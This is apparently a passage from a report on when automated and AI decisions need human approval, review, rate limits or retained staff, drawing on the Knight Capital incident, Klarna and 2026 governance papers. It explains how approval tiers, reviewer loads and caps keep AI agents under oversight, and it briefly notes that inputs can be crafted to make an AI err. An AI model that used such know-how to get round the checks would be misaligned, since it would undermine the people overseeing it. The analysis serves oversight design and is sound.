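Several rules published in 2026 reach similar results by sorting actions into classes. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent may read low-risk data under narrow permissions, and a server checks medium-risk operations. The owner must approve again before the agent sends external messages, makes payments, deletes data, changes permissions or releases software. Such a list is easy to implement, but it treats a €100 refund like a €100,000 transfer, and asking the owner to approve every small refund would cause approval fatigue. Requiring approval only for payments above a set amount would fix most of this.

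*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* bases the need for a human decision on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and lets organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. In the cost rule, that reliability means a lower p. The paper's principle on human oversight doesn't list the chance that someone notices an error. That chance matters in the benefit denial, because the office can easily reverse the decision but seldom learns that it should.

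Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, comes closest to the cost rule. He uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy an AI may have in software security: how much harm an error would do, whether people can undo it, how fast someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. He puts reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". When there is no time to ask a person, he would let the AI take reversible actions within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, and people would check a sample afterwards.

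Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low. The cost rule gives a threshold, but only to an organisation that can estimate the numbers in it. Ghanem's criterion about attackers covers a case that the cost rule misses, because p can rise when someone is trying to make the AI err. An AI that errs on 2% of ordinary claims may err on most of the claims that a fraudster designs to fool it.

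Reviewers also have limited time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, which protects the catch rate. If more cases arrive, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. To reduce delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests letting the agent carry on with steps that don't depend on the action awaiting approval.

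### When harm outruns detection

The cost rule treats errors as separate events that each do a fixed amount of harm. That assumption failed at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. The program, which did not use AI, no longer tracked which orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

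Nobody could have approved 1,500 orders a second. Staff had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails about an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

Reversing trades afterwards recovered little. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Daily Maverick adds that the exchange cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price. The other party to each trade might already have resold the shares. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. Knight could not get back to one, because stopping the program still left it with several billion dollars in unwanted positions.

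Exchanges could cancel more trades, but then honest traders wouldn't know which of their purchases would stand. After a sudden market plunge in May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier level. According to SEC testimony, the way they chose that cutoff was neither clear nor transparent. They later adopted fixed thresholds. For shares in which a sharp price change has triggered a trading halt, Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives the thresholds as 10% from the trigger price for shares costing up to $25 and 3% for those above $50. Such halts also limited the damage from Knight's orders, according to the SEC chair's statement in CMS's *SEC* (2012).

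Since then, American exchanges have come to rely less on cancelling trades. A notice on govinfo, the US government's document site, describes a change the SEC approved in 2022 that restricts later review of trades where automatic price bands already give similar protection. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, trades during normal hours qualify for such a review only in exceptions the rule lists, such as trades in shares that the price bands don't cover.

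When harm builds up this fast, an automatic limit is more effective than either a reviewer or a refund. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking an adequate control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Almost any such control would have caught the difference between 212 orders going in and four million coming out. If the losses built up evenly, a limit that stopped the program after a minute would have kept them to about $10 million. The insurer should likewise cap how many refunds its AI can pay in an hour, even though no single refund is worth reviewing.

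### Small steps and careless ones

An hourly cap doesn't help with changes that take years. Suppose the insurer moves one type of claim from its staff to the AI every month. At the time of each move, it could reverse the change within a week by giving the claims back to the people who used to handle them. But after three years most of those people have left, and the insurer can't go back.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, call this "automation debt". They calculate the share of a process's total working time that the firm has automated. A share of 80% or more triggers a warning, unless the law requires human involvement in at least one step. In their example of a five-step loan process, automating every step triggers the warning. If a person supervises the lending decision, as regulation requires, the share is still at the 80% threshold, but the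 warning disappears.

The measure is useful for looking at the whole process, but the exception is too generous, because a legal requirement doesn't ensure that the person still knows how to do the job. Counting minutes can also mislead, because a two-minute decision to refuse a loan matters more than an hour of copying data and may take the most experience of any step.

People may also take less care because they know they can undo mistakes. For the insurer, finding and fixing 90% of errors cuts the average loss per error from €3,000 to €750. If its staff then stopped testing new versions of the AI properly, the error rate would have to rise from 2% to 8% to cancel the insurer's saving. Its customers could be worse off well before that point, because at 8% four times as many of them would have to wait for a correction. The insurer could charge the cost of each reversal to the team that runs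 the AI, which would give that team a reason to prevent errors.

### Can an organisation bring people back?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed its mind about automation. It had claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000. In May 2025 he said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

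The change was much smaller than the headlines suggested. The new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and generally still didn't replace employees who left. Siemiatkowski later said that the change didn't necessarily mean mass rehiring, according to ITPro.

Klarna had also never got rid of its human agents. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, it still used "the few thousand human agents" supplied by outside contractors, and hoped to replace them with the freelancers. Its experience suggests that a company can change course while it still has people doing the job and can easily hire more. It provides little evidence about whether a hospital could rebuild a radiology department it had closed.

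*AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human skill and judgement that remains after an organisation removes an AI system. Removing the system does not by itself restore the old abilities, though managers may expect it to, because the people who had them have left or are out of practice, and much of what they knew was never in a manual.

Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore applies to the decision to let experienced staff go. The insurer can switch off its AI tomorrow, but it may not be able to rehire a claims handler with twenty years' experience. If it expects to know the AI's true error rate in a year, it has a reason to keep some of its experienced handlers until then. Their wages are the price of keeping the choice open, and the insurer won't get that money back if the AI works well.

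### Pricing or requiring a human fallback

Ordinary calculations of what automation saves leave out the cost of losing this ability. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, want firms to estimate that cost before they automate a role. Under their method, a firm considers automating a role only if it expects a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores the role's risk from 0 to 1 on unwritten knowledge, resilience, regulation and trust, and keeps a person involved if any score is 0.70 or higher. In their examples, the firm automates invoice entry but keeps people in charge of reviewing software architecture, which scores 0.80 for unwritten knowledge.

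The cost of bringing back human oversight has surprisingly little influence on the regulation score. It makes up a fifth of the score and is capped at €500,000, so a bank that would need €50 million to rebuild a department scores no worse on cost than one that would need €500,000. The researchers agreed on the weights within their laboratory and have not yet validated them against real outcomes.

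Bauer considers whether contracts could reward firms that keep the skill. Suppose an AI fails in 10% of jobs. One firm's staff rescue 80% of the failures, and another's rescue 20%. If both firms promise to pay €10,000 for each failure that reaches a customer, the first pays an average of €200 per job and the second €800. A customer could therefore take a generous promise as a sign of skilled staff. If the AI fails in only 1% of jobs, the averages fall to €20 and €80, and a firm has to promise far more to send the same signal. Such a promise may be unenforceable, since courts in some countries reject agreed damages that are out of proportion to the loss.

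Insurance can further weaken a firm's incentive to keep its skills. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), more insurance for AI liability doesn't help customers recognise firms that have kept their skills unless insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI. If every firm in a class pays the same premium, a firm that trains its staff gets no discount for it.

A regulator could instead require the skill directly. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the practice and testing rules for reactor operators. In their simulation, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from errors finds 23% of them when its automated checker first fails, while one that bears all the harm finds 50%. According to Singh and colleagues, firms may also invest too little because workers can take their skills to a competitor.

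The main objection to such requirements is that they can make organisations pay for people who are hardly ever needed. Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation with the best checker would spend about 15% more to ensure that it could always find half of the errors during a breakdown. Organisations with weaker checkers would spend nothing extra, because they keep enough skill anyway. A uniform rule would therefore add the most cost for organisations with the best AI.

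For the invented insurer, ten claims handlers who each work 1,600 hours a year at €32 an hour cost about €0.5 million a year. If the AI breaks down seriously once in twenty years, keeping them only for breakdowns is worthwhile if they save more than €10 million each time. Asking customers to wait two weeks, or paying small claims without checking them, would almost certainly be cheaper. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation that can safely wait may need few people in reserve, or none.

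An emergency department can't suspend its service or train a radiologist in two weeks, so it has a much better case for paying to keep radiologists in reserve. While the AI is working, these radiologists can read some scans without it and review the riskiest of the others, which keeps them in practice and catches errors.
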